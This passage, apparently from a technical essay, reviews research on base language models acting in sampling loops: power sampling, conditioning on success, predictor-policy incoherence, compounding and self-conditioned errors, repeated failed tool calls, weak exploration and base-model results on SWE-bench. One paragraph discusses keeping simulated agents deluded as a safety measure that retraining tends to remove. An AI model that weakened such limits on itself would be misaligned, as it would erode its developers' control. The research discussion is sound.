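1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version with probability min(1, r), where r = [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)] and q is the probability of proposing one version when starting from the other.
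4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

Power sampling changes no weights and uses no answer key, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 percent at a low temperature and 74.8 percent with power sampling. After reinforcement learning on problems of the same kind, it solved 78.5 percent. A base model can therefore do far better than its typical output, although lowering the temperature alone achieved about three quarters of power sampling's gain.

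Follow-up work in 2026 made the method faster but its explanation less convincing. *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops many candidate answers in parallel, reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that neither Power-SMC nor the original method gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. They tried a cruder procedure that writes 16 answers in parallel at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most probable. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0 percent of MATH500, against 70.6 percent for Power-SMC and 63.1 percent for low temperature alone. They also trained the same model to match the power distribution more faithfully, and its answers became very short, because a short text has a higher probability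 than a long one. The approximate methods avoid this problem only because they don't get close to the power distribution.

Karan and Du's sampler helps less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on AIME, a much harder competition. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of problems solved fell from 10.0 to 9.6 percent on the 2024 problems and rose from 9.6 to 13.8 percent on the 2025 problems. Always taking the most likely token gave 16.7 and 13.3 percent, respectively. The sampler also roughly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition.

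Sharpening can even make a majority vote pick the wrong answer. Suppose a model has three ways of reaching the right answer, each with probability 0.2, and one way of reaching a particular wrong answer, with probability 0.3. If we sample many answers and take the most common, the right one wins by 0.6 to 0.3. Sharpening with α = 4 changes the weights to 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 for the right answer and 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer wins. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling lowered the accuracy of such votes in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

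As in chess, only a few choices seem to matter. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain about the next token.

These experiments used questions that a model answers in one go. In a sampling loop, the program can rewrite a command any number of times before running it, but afterwards it can't return to the earlier state unless someone can reset the environment. The sampler can therefore sharpen each action, but not the run as a whole.

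### Asking for a successful run

Another way to get better than typical behaviour is outcome conditioning, which means sampling actions from the model given that the run ends well. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a sequence model on records that list, at each step, the total reward still to come, the situation and the action. To use the model, a program writes in a high reward and the model fills in the action. On Atari video games and other standard tasks, this matched or beat the best comparable methods of the time. An informal version for language models is a prompt that introduces the coming text as a prize-winning solution.

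Bayes' rule shows what the request does:

P(a | s, success) ∝ P(a | s) × P(success | s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. The first factor on the right is how often the demonstrators took the action, and the second is how often they succeeded after taking it. An action gains probability if success tended to follow it in the records, whatever the reason.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that when a model is conditioned on a requested score, its actual score follows the request up to about the highest score in its training data, then drops sharply.

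### Mistaking luck for skill

A run can succeed by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives the example of a game with three actions, which the demonstrators choose equally often. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, one of which gives 1 half of the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. Of the runs that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. More data would not help, because these are already the correct proportions for runs that end with a reward of 1.

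The successful runs give a false picture of the world, since the gamble always wins in them. Paster and colleagues prove that a loop can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing about how the environment responded:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, outcome)

Their remedy is to group the training runs so that a run's group does not depend on luck, and to label each run with its group's average reward. In the example, each action would form a group, and the gamble would be labelled −2.5, so a request for a reward of 1 would produce only the safe action. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this method raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. However, it requires training the model on relabelled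 data, so it cannot help someone who has only a finished base model.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, sets out when conditioning on return finds the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the result as requiring an environment almost free of chance, data that cover expert behaviour, and one best action for each level of reward. Many standard tests are close to free of chance, which helps explain the early successes, but conversations and traffic are not.

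### The three-card game

Conditioning on success can also fail because the demonstrators were weak. The loop then chooses an action as if a less able agent were going to make the later moves, a problem Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

Their example is a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

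Suppose the demonstrators play at random. They win with three diamonds in 1/8 of all games and after an opening heart in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, for a total of 3/8. The share of winning games that open with a diamond is therefore (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3. A model that predicts these players perfectly and is conditioned on winning will open with a diamond, the better card, only a third of the time.

If the loop opens with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. It wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games. The loop always wins after opening with a diamond, but the model weights that opening by how often random players win from there, which is only a quarter of the time.

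Luck also keeps the loop from always winning, because an opening heart wins only by chance. To separate the two effects, suppose the demonstrators still chose the first card at random but always followed a diamond with two more. The conditioned loop would then open with a diamond 2/3 of the time and win 5/6 of its games. Luck therefore accounts for half of the gap between the loop's original win rate and 100%, and the demonstrators' weak later play accounts for the other half. In a game without chance, a perfect predictor conditioned on winning would always win, because it would draw every move from winning games only.

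The plain loop, which samples actions without conditioning on success, doesn't have this problem, because its later moves are as random as the model predicts. The problem arises when conditioning improves the later moves but the agent chooses its first move without accounting for that improvement. The resulting agents are too cautious and avoid plans that succeed only after several good moves in a row.

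### Retraining on the loop's own runs

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to run the conditioned loop, train the model on the results, ask for success again, and repeat. In the card game, the retrained model has seen that an opening diamond leads to a win every time, so it rates the card more highly:

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrators | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Loop conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
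| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Each retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, because diamonds now win twice as often as hearts.

To state this in general, let π be a policy and R = 1 mean success. Conditioning on success turns π into a new policy:

G(π)(a | s) = p_π(a | s, R = 1)

Here p_π is the probability when the agent follows π. The incoherence of π is the total distance between the two policies over all situations s:

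κ(π) = Σ D_KL( G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero exactly when the two are identical. Incoherence is therefore zero when conditioning on success no longer changes the model's action probabilities.

Douglas and colleagues prove that if we apply G again and again, the policy converges to an optimal one and its incoherence falls to zero. The theorem assumes that:

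- the task has a fixed number of steps, a fixed starting state, and finitely many states and actions;
- the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next;
- the reward is either 0 or 1, comes at the end, and depends only on the last state and action;
- the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state;
- each retraining reproduces G exactly.

For a task with a single step, the proof is short. After k rounds, the probability of an action is proportional to

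π₀(a) × P(R = 1 | a)^k

where π₀ is the starting policy. Actions with lower success rates therefore die out exponentially, including gambles that merely got lucky in the original data. For longer tasks, the proof works backwards. The last move becomes optimal by the same argument, so the model comes to judge the second-last move by what a good player would do after it, and so on back to the first.

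Convergence can be slow. If one action succeeds 51 percent of the time and another 50 percent, it takes about 35 rounds to double the odds in favour of the better one. Convergence also requires every action to have some probability, and in practice that probability must be large enough for the action to be sampled. A language model gives every possible command a probability above zero, but if the right one comes up once in a billion samples, nobody is likely to record it succeeding.

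### Padlocks and tic-tac-toe

Retraining should also fix self-delusion. The actions in the loop's own runs aren't based on information hidden from the model, so a model trained on those runs learns how often the actions really work. This requires an environment that shows what happened, but not the expert that counterfactual teaching needs.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings are the same in every game and five are random. The demonstrators know the whole code and flip only the switches that need flipping. A small transformer trained on their games learns that the lock opens once a demonstrator has flipped their last switch. When the transformer plays by itself, it doesn't know the five random settings, but it still predicts success after flipping those switches.

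The experimenters measured this delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. It fell from 1.386 to 0.177 after retraining. A model certain of success when the true chance was one in four would also score 1.386. But the share of locks opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05 percent, so the demonstrations had been valuable despite the delusion they caused.

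Once the ten known switches are right, flipping each of the other five once, one after another, tries 6 of their 32 possible settings, which would open the lock in 19 percent of games. Both scores are a little below that, so the retrained model probably didn't search much further, even though it had learned that its guesses often fail. This may explain why it opened so few more locks.

The researchers tested for incoherence using tic-tac-toe. They trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, then had it play an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. Moving first, the model scored 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on a win. The conditioned score rose to 0.82 after one round of retraining on 10,000 of the model's own games, and to 0.83 after a second round. The model's score when moving second rose from 0.62 to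 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the retraining games.

The measured incoherence did not fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the long run. Even in the card game, the first card's contribution to incoherence rises slightly before it falls, from 0.057 for the random players to 0.059, and then to 0.057, 0.044 and 0.028. Still, the uneven results mean that the experiment doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the better play after retraining. Extra practice against this particular opponent could have produced the same scores.

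### From small models to large ones

Both failures can occur in these small models, but we can't infer from them how much either one worsens a large language model's performance. Douglas and colleagues list studying full-scale language models as the next step, and suggest that incoherence may be partly why such models need careful prompts.

The problem is probably smaller for large models, because people who write on the web vary enormously in skill, and Karvonen's chess models show that even a small predictor can estimate skill from the moves so far. In the card game, all the demonstrators are equally bad, so a good move gives no evidence about who is playing. If only one demonstrator in ten were an expert who always played three diamonds, the conditioned loop would open with a diamond 49 percent of the time instead of 33, and would win 74 percent of its games. If the prompt made it certain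 that the player was an expert, the loop would win every time. Inferring skill from earlier moves can also make the loop play worse, as it did after the random chess openings.

Douglas and colleagues raise the possibility of keeping these weaknesses on purpose. A developer might choose training data so that a very capable predictor simulates agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can bring about, which would limit the harm those agents could do. However, their theorem implies that retraining the model on its successful runs will tend to remove this safeguard, and developers already have a strong reason to retrain this way because it makes the model better at its tasks.

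## Errors, repetition and exploration over long runs

The card game in the last section lasted three moves, but fixing a software bug can take dozens of actions, and larger projects take thousands. Small mistakes matter more in long runs because each one changes the situation in which the loop takes its next action.

Suppose someone trains a steering system on recordings of good drivers. The recordings show many cars in the middle of the lane and hardly any halfway onto the verge. If the system drifts towards the verge, it has few examples to copy, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this process, which researchers call compounding error.

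Compounding error comes from inaccurate predictions, so better prediction fixes it, but self-delusion can occur even when predictions are perfect. A system that accurately predicted what a good driver would do in every position, including on the verge, would steer back onto the road. In the earlier example with the weather forecast, though, it would still treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

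### One error in a hundred steps

In the simplest model of a long run, the loop gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins everything. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. At 99 percent reliability, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length at which the success rate falls to s:

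H(s) = ln s / ln p

The success rate falls to 50 percent at 69 steps if each step is 99 percent reliable, and at 693 steps if each is 99.9 percent reliable. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the loop can complete. Improving reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point, but it would make the feasible task length ten times greater.

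An accident needs only one wrong step, so accidents become more likely as a run gets longer. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running a destructive command, a run of 100 steps has a 9.5 percent chance of doing so at least once.

The formula assumes that nothing can undo an error, which is often false. A programmer who breaks a file sees the tests fail and restores it. Suppose the loop has a 1 percent chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20 percent chance per step of recovering. It will then be on track about 95 percent of the time, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million.

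The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. But sampling from an accurate predictor of many authors is equivalent to picking one author at random and imitating that author throughout, so errors cluster in the runs that imitate error-prone authors. Suppose nine authors in ten make errors on 1 percent of steps, and the tenth on 20 percent. The average error rate is 2.9 percent. If errors were independent at that rate, only 5 percent of 100-step runs would be free of mistakes. With clustering, 33 percent are. Clustering makes error-free runs more common, but it also means that a run with one error will probably have others.

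### Errors that grow with the square of the run

Ross and Bagnell's best-known result concerns tasks that can lose something at every step, such as staying on the road. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose an imitator has a probability ε of making an error at each step, and is completely lost after its first one. In a run of H steps, an error at step t then costs all the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is

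Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

If ε is 0.001, the imitator loses an average of 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

DAgger addresses compounding errors by having an expert correct the learner's own runs, but pretraining provides no such expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger, shows that training with these corrections can limit mistakes to growing in proportion to the length of the run.

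### What log-loss training changes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth depends on how the imitator learns. Theorists had long considered it a basic weakness of learning from recordings. The older analysis counts wrong guesses step by step, and its guarantee for the error rate per step doesn't improve when the recorded runs get longer. Log-loss, which pretraining minimises, adds up over a run to the negative logarithm of the probability of all its actions, so minimising it fits whole runs.

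Their proof rests on a simple observation. Until an imitator first departs from its demonstrator, both are in the same situations. The chance of departing somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether we measure it along the demonstrator's runs or the imitator's own, and good predictions on the recordings guarantee good behaviour in the loop. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is

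J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

J(π*) and J(π̂) are the average total rewards of the demonstrator and the imitator, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded runs, and |Π| is the number of policies that the model could represent. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 recorded runs, 1,000 possible policies and δ = 0.01, the imitator loses less than 1 percent of R, however many steps a run has. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the loss grows in proportion to H rather than H².

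Foster and colleagues show that with log-loss training, the error rate per step can fall as the recorded runs get longer. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given.

The result requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The model must also see everything the demonstrator's actions depend on, which rules out the hidden information that causes self-delusion. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the guarantee is weaker and improves only with the square root of the number of runs. Then, in tasks with a reward at every step, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the run length. This case is the relevant one for base models, because people who write on the web are far from deterministic.

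In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the gap between expert and imitator did not grow with the length of the run, but it did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the expert network, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

A language model almost certainly doesn't meet the condition of exact representation, because no network of limited size can reproduce the distribution of all text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compared the model's and the demonstrators' probabilities for whole sequences using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. Even if some available model is within ε² of the demonstrators, next-token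 training can pick one whose distance is proportional to ε²H, so the error again grows with the length H.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training method that adds up a loss for each token has this problem in the worst case. A different statistical method avoids it but requires an impractical amount of computing. For a simple class of models, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better than next-token prediction, given a standard assumption from cryptography. These results describe worst cases, so we can't infer from them how fast errors accumulate in any real language model.

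### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, apparently all post-trained chat models, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

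All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that was right 95.5 percent of the time on every turn would do about as well, so the near-perfect score on the first turn was a poor guide to later ones. Larger models lasted considerably more turns, even though a smaller model already had all the knowledge the task requires.

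To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with varying mixtures of right and wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, the models were less accurate than on the first turn, so a long history lowers accuracy by itself. This decline mostly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But all the models, including the largest, made more errors when the history contained more wrong answers. The researchers call this the self-conditioning effect.

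An accurate predictor should show some self-conditioning. In the example with careful and careless authors, one error raises the probability that the author is careless from 10 to 69 percent, and the predicted error rate for the next step from 2.9 to 14 percent. Someone reading another person's work would be right to make this inference. Karvonen's chess model similarly played worse after random openings.

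However, this inference alone can't explain why average accuracy falls during a run. In the example, the average error rate across all runs stays at 2.9 percent at every step, because runs without errors become more reliable while the others become less so. The average error rate rises if the model makes slips that its predicted author would not have made, for instance because it can't add reliably without writing out the sum. The text then contains more errors than a careful author would produce, and the model shifts towards predicting a careless one. This resembles self-delusion, since the slips weren't caused by any author's carelessness.

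Several remedies had different effects:

- **Thinking.** Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, removed the effect. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.
- **A shorter context.** Showing the model only the most recent turns let it continue for longer. This works for a running total because the latest total is all that matters, but many tasks depend on older information.
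- **Voting.** Taking the most common of several answers from Gemma 3 12B helped only slightly, even when the samples used as many tokens as written reasoning.
- **Self-checking.** Asking Gemma 3 models to check their previous total helped at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly benefited and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

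Models that reasoned only because the prompt asked them to still showed self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the thinking models less likely to continue patterns in the text. Another possible reason is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning doesn't refer to earlier answers. If reinforcement learning is the cause, a base model in a sampling loop would lack this protection.

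Thinking also let models do much longer calculations within a single answer. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four numbers from the dictionary, whereas its thinking counterpart R1 could add more than 100. GPT-5, now over a year old, could add 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy. If its errors were independent, 80 percent accuracy would mean about one error per 9,750 steps.

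Keeping a running total is an artificial task, but agents fail in similar ways on other tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20 percent of those from GAIA, 33 percent from WebShop and 48 percent from ALFWorld. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats its mistakes may simply never have known what to do.

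### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a command fails, the sampling loop adds both the command and the error message to the text. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this made six small instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to try the same thing again.

The main experiment used a simulated office with 12 tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. Gumaan altered correct tool calls to include errors typical of small models, such as a missing argument. He compared the probability a model gave each faulty call before the attempt with the probability it gave once the text showed that the call had failed. On average, the faulty call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

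Averaged across models, a loop that always took the most likely token would have written the same faulty call in 19 percent of cases after the failure, and in none before it. The two smallest models, both from the SmolLM2 family, would have repeated the call more than 40 percent of the time, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B would never have done so.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral reply that the system had recorded the call. About 83 percent of the effect remained, so most of it comes from having the call in the text, where the model can copy it. Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. A second failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely. When three of the models repaired faulty Python programs, the effect per token was about the same size.

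To see what this does to complete runs, Gumaan let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks with up to six steps each, always taking the most likely token:

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
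| Keep both but block the exact call | 42% | 8% |
| Delete the failed step | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition, because a loop without randomness always produces the same call from the same text. Blocking repeats largely stopped them but didn't help the model solve more tasks. The model often wrote prose where the program expected a tool call, which blocking repeats can't fix. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition was within the margin of error, and Gumaan doesn't explain the improvement.

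Within the SmolLM2 family, larger models showed a smaller effect, and all six models are tiny by current standards. If the trend continued, the effect would vanish between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which models are included, but Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate. Base models also get stuck. Qin and colleagues had to allow for repetition in their bug-fixing runs, but Gumaan's figures don't show how often base models get stuck.

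### The cost of past errors

Past failures can hurt an agent's performance even when it doesn't repeat them. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7 percent of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 percent of the text. These figures don't show that the failures caused the difference, because harder tasks also produce more failed actions.

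The researchers therefore stopped runs partway through and continued each one from the same state with different histories, some with one to three extra failed actions and others with neutral turns of the same length. Neither addition changed the simulated house or the number of actions the model had left. The extra failures lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, and the neutral turns by 0.9 to 5.9. In matched comparisons, the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral turns did. This effect is real but far too small to explain the drop from 40.1 to 6.7 percent, most of which probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks.

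Removing one real failure from the history raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The larger gain was measured on a different set of runs, those with at least two failures, and may be partly due to the shorter text.

Deleting failures helped Wang and colleagues' agent but made Gumaan's repeat itself. Randomness may explain the difference, because a loop that samples its actions can produce a different call from the same text, while Gumaan's always produced the same one.

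The models in these studies are all post-trained, apparently including Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues call it a "base model", but they mean that they had not yet trained it further themselves. Self-conditioning and copying both look like ordinary text continuation, so base models probably show them at least as strongly, but these experiments don't test that.

Past errors also affect repeated attempts at larger tasks. Gumaan cites a statistical model that Yang (2026) fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs that Qin and colleagues used. The model estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times higher when a failed attempt was still in the text. Assuming that attempts were independent overestimated the chance of at least one success in three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

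### Why a good imitator may not explore

A loop that avoids all these errors can still fail if its actions never uncover the information the task requires. Exploration means taking an action for the information it will provide, even if another action looks immediately better. Training a model to predict actions doesn't inherently favor exploration, and the demonstrators it learned from may not have needed to explore.

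*From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system in which a language model proposes subgoals, such as "grasp the teapot", and a separate controller carries them out. The planner doesn't know which of several possible environments it is in. It learns from records in which an expert who does know supplies the best next subgoal. The earlier actions in each record come from a policy that lacks this knowledge, so they give no false evidence about the environment, and the planner avoids self-delusion. If its predictions are perfect, it follows the rule that led to Thompson sampling in the five-armed bandit. This rule usually explores a little, because the planner sometimes chooses the subgoal the expert would give in a less likely environment.

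He and colleagues construct a case where this isn't enough. A safe subgoal always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky one always gives 1 in one of N environments, but in the others it gives 1 less than half of the time and 0 otherwise. An expert therefore chooses the risky subgoal only in that one environment. If all environments are equally likely at the start, the planner chooses it with probability 1/N. The safe subgoal has the same result everywhere, so the planner learns nothing by choosing it.

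Suppose there are 100 environments and the planner is in the good one. In 100 attempts, it has a 37 percent chance of never trying the risky subgoal. Even if it does try once and succeeds, the probability that it is in the good environment rises only from 1 to about 4 percent, so it will usually go back to the safe subgoal. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, is at least

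0.5T × (1 − 1/N)^T

over T attempts. If N grows along with T, the regret grows in proportion to T, so the planner isn't catching up with the expert.

The proposed remedy is to replace the planner in a small, randomly chosen share of attempts with a policy designed to tell the environments apart. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker if some environments are hard to tell apart.

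The failure is a worst case. With a fixed number of environments, the planner would eventually try the risky subgoal often enough to learn. Only one environment in 100 is the good one, so a planner that performs badly there may still do well on average. He and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2023) proved an average-case guarantee for a transformer trained to predict optimal actions. Its regret, averaged over the environments it might face, grows only with the square root of T, without any added exploration.

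### Learning from records of learning

Lee and colleagues' model can explore because each training example pairs an incomplete history with the best action. When the history fits several environments, the model learns to spread its probability over the actions that would be best in each. Web text seldom contains such pairs, because an expert's actions usually follow the expert's own earlier actions, which already reflect what the expert knew.

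Laskin and colleagues (2022) instead trained a transformer on the whole learning histories of reinforcement learning algorithms, from clumsy first attempts to skilled play. To predict the next action in such a history, a model has to predict how the learner improves. In a new task, it can therefore try different actions at first and then favour whatever worked, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

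Learning histories also largely avoid the cause of self-delusion. A learning algorithm starts without the answer and learns it from results in the record, so its early actions don't reveal hidden knowledge. However, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) points out that experiments of this kind have used restricted environments and models trained from scratch. A base model's training data includes some records of people learning by trial and error, such as debugging sessions, mixed with a great deal of writing by people who already knew the answer. We therefore have to measure how much a base model explores.

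### Tests on slot machines

Multi-armed bandits are a convenient test of exploration because a player who never tries an arm can't find out whether it is the best. According to Schmied and colleagues, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) had found that language models don't explore reliably in such settings. Schmied and colleagues studied why, using Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They describe these models as "pre-trained", which doesn't necessarily mean they were base models.

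Each model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds, with a list of all its earlier choices and rewards. In games with ten arms, the two larger models tried 65 percent of the arms on average when they wrote out their reasoning, and the smallest tried 40 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 percent. A player choosing at random would try more than 99 percent of them in 50 rounds. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45 percent.

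The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds and kept pulling the best one they had found. They still earned more than a random player, but much less than a standard bandit algorithm that is designed to try arms it has little data on.

When the researchers gave the smallest model histories in which one arm appeared again and again, it chose that arm up to 96 percent of the time, even if that arm's rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time and usually chose the arm with the best rewards so far. The small model's behaviour resembles that of the bandit loop that treated its own pulls as evidence of an expert's knowledge, but simple copying would produce the same choices, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

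The models' written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in 64 percent of those cases they chose the arm with the best rewards so far instead of following that reasoning. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a model can describe a sensible way to explore and then not follow it, and a sampling loop does nothing to prevent this.

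## How base models perform as agents before fine-tuning

Most of the language models in the last section had already been post-trained. Direct tests of base models in a task loop are rare because the programs that run agents expect a model to follow instructions and write commands in a fixed format for dozens of turns. *APTBench*, published in 2025, described such tests as "not feasible" and instead used multiple-choice and completion questions based on records of agents at work. A year later, several members of the same team ran the full tests, which are the bug-fixing runs by Qin and colleagues introduced in the first section. These runs are the most direct evidence of how competently base models act in a loop.

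The figures for older models come from tests that hardly involve a loop. The research organisation METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put it at 2 seconds for GPT-2, a base model from 2019. To measure such short horizons, they wrote 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files, one of them named `credentials.txt`, most likely contains a password. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so they tested two similar models instead, one of which had already had instruction tuning. The same study gave o3, a post-trained model from 2025, a time horizon of 110 minutes. But o3 also differs from GPT-2 in nearly every other way, so post-training can't explain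 the whole gap.

### Six base models on real bugs

Qin and colleagues ran six open-weight base models eight times on each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They adapted two existing agent programs for this, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They also used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching. Except for the column that counts bugs, the figures are percentages of tasks solved:

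| Base model | SWE-agent, one attempt | SWE-agent, within eight attempts | Bugs fixed in all eight (of 500) | OpenHands, one attempt | Terminal-Bench, one attempt | BrowseComp-Plus, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
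| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

A model trained only to predict text can fix more than a third of these bugs on the first attempt. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with OpenHands had the best result within eight attempts, at 61.8 percent. On the other two benchmarks, the best models solved about 45 percent of tasks within eight attempts.

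Size explains little of the difference between models. GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, fixed fewer bugs than Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion. Anyone can download all six models, and we can't infer from their results how well the leading companies' unreleased base models would do.

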